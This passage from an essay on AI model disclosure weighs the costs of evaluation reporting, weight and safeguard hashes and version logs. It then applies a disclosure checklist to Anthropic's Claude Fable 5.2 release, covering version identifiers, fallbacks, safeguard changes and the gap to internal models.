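Filling in the template takes little work if the developer has already run the tests, but recruiting experts for a human comparison can be expensive. Companies may also worry that a detailed account of a biological weapons evaluation would help someone build a weapon, or that later models would train on the published questions. They can withhold the questions and still report the number of attempts, the tools and the grading method. STREAM would make results easier to interpret, but readers could not use it to confirm that customers receive the model described.

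A closed developer could identify each version of a model by publishing hashes of its weights and safeguards in the system card. Replicate computes such hashes for the models it hosts. The hashes would not reveal the contents, so trade secrecy is a weak objection, although competitors could see how often the company made changes. Keeping every old version available would cost much more because each one needs computing capacity, and a developer would have a good security reason to withdraw a version whose safeguards had failed.

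Separate codes for the weights and the safeguards would avoid some of that conflict. The developer could replace a faulty classifier immediately, and trackers would see that the underlying model was the same. They would still need an auditor to confirm that the developer was running the files the codes identify.

The cheapest useful set of measures is a dated log of component changes, the exact version identifier beside each score, and protection for good-faith testers. None of these requires a developer to reveal how it trained a model. Repeated evaluations and permanent access to old versions cost much more, so it makes sense to reserve them for the most capable models.

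### A checklist for one release

A tracker can judge disclosure by checking whether public documents include the details that affect a measurement. The example below is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November 2026. The information comes from Anthropic's documents and outside testers' pages.

| Question | Answered? | What the public documents establish |
|---|---|---|
| What does the release contain? | Yes | One underlying model, sold as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
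| How do the products differ? | Yes | Fable has stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards |
| Can a tester fix the version? | Yes | Anthropic has documented fixed identifiers since the Claude 4.6 generation |
| Can a tester confirm that customers get the evaluated version? | No | Anthropic offered no public way to check this as of August 2026 |
| Do outside scores state the settings? | Mostly | Artificial Analysis gives the effort level and fallback setting; ARC Prize scores the model in two harnesses |
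| How much of a score comes from another model? | Partly | Anthropic lists the subjects that cause a fallback, but the known share of about 4% of output tokens comes from tests of Fable 5.1 |
| Can outsiders test the blocked subjects? | Partly | Verified cybersecurity and biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 |
| Will the company announce later changes to safeguards? | Partly | Anthropic did so for Fable 5 in June, July and August, but the state laws may not require it |
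| How far ahead are the company's internal models? | No | Employees told Axios of far more powerful models, and Anthropic's spokesperson gave no figure |

A "yes" means that the public has an answer, which may not have been verified. The number of answers matters less than which ones are missing, because the answers a tracker needs depend on its purpose. Fable 5.2's documentation is good enough for a comparison of coding or office work, provided that the tracker records any fallbacks, but not for a public estimate of the underlying model's ability in biology.

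The last row matters most for forecasting AI progress inside Anthropic. Anthropic could improve that answer without describing any unreleased model by publishing, every three months, the highest score that any model in internal use had reached on a test also run on public models. The extra work would be small, because Anthropic already has to send California confidential summaries of its internal risk assessments on roughly that schedule. Its main objection would probably be that rivals could see how far ahead it was. Publishing each score three months late would reduce that concern and still let forecasters measure the gap.
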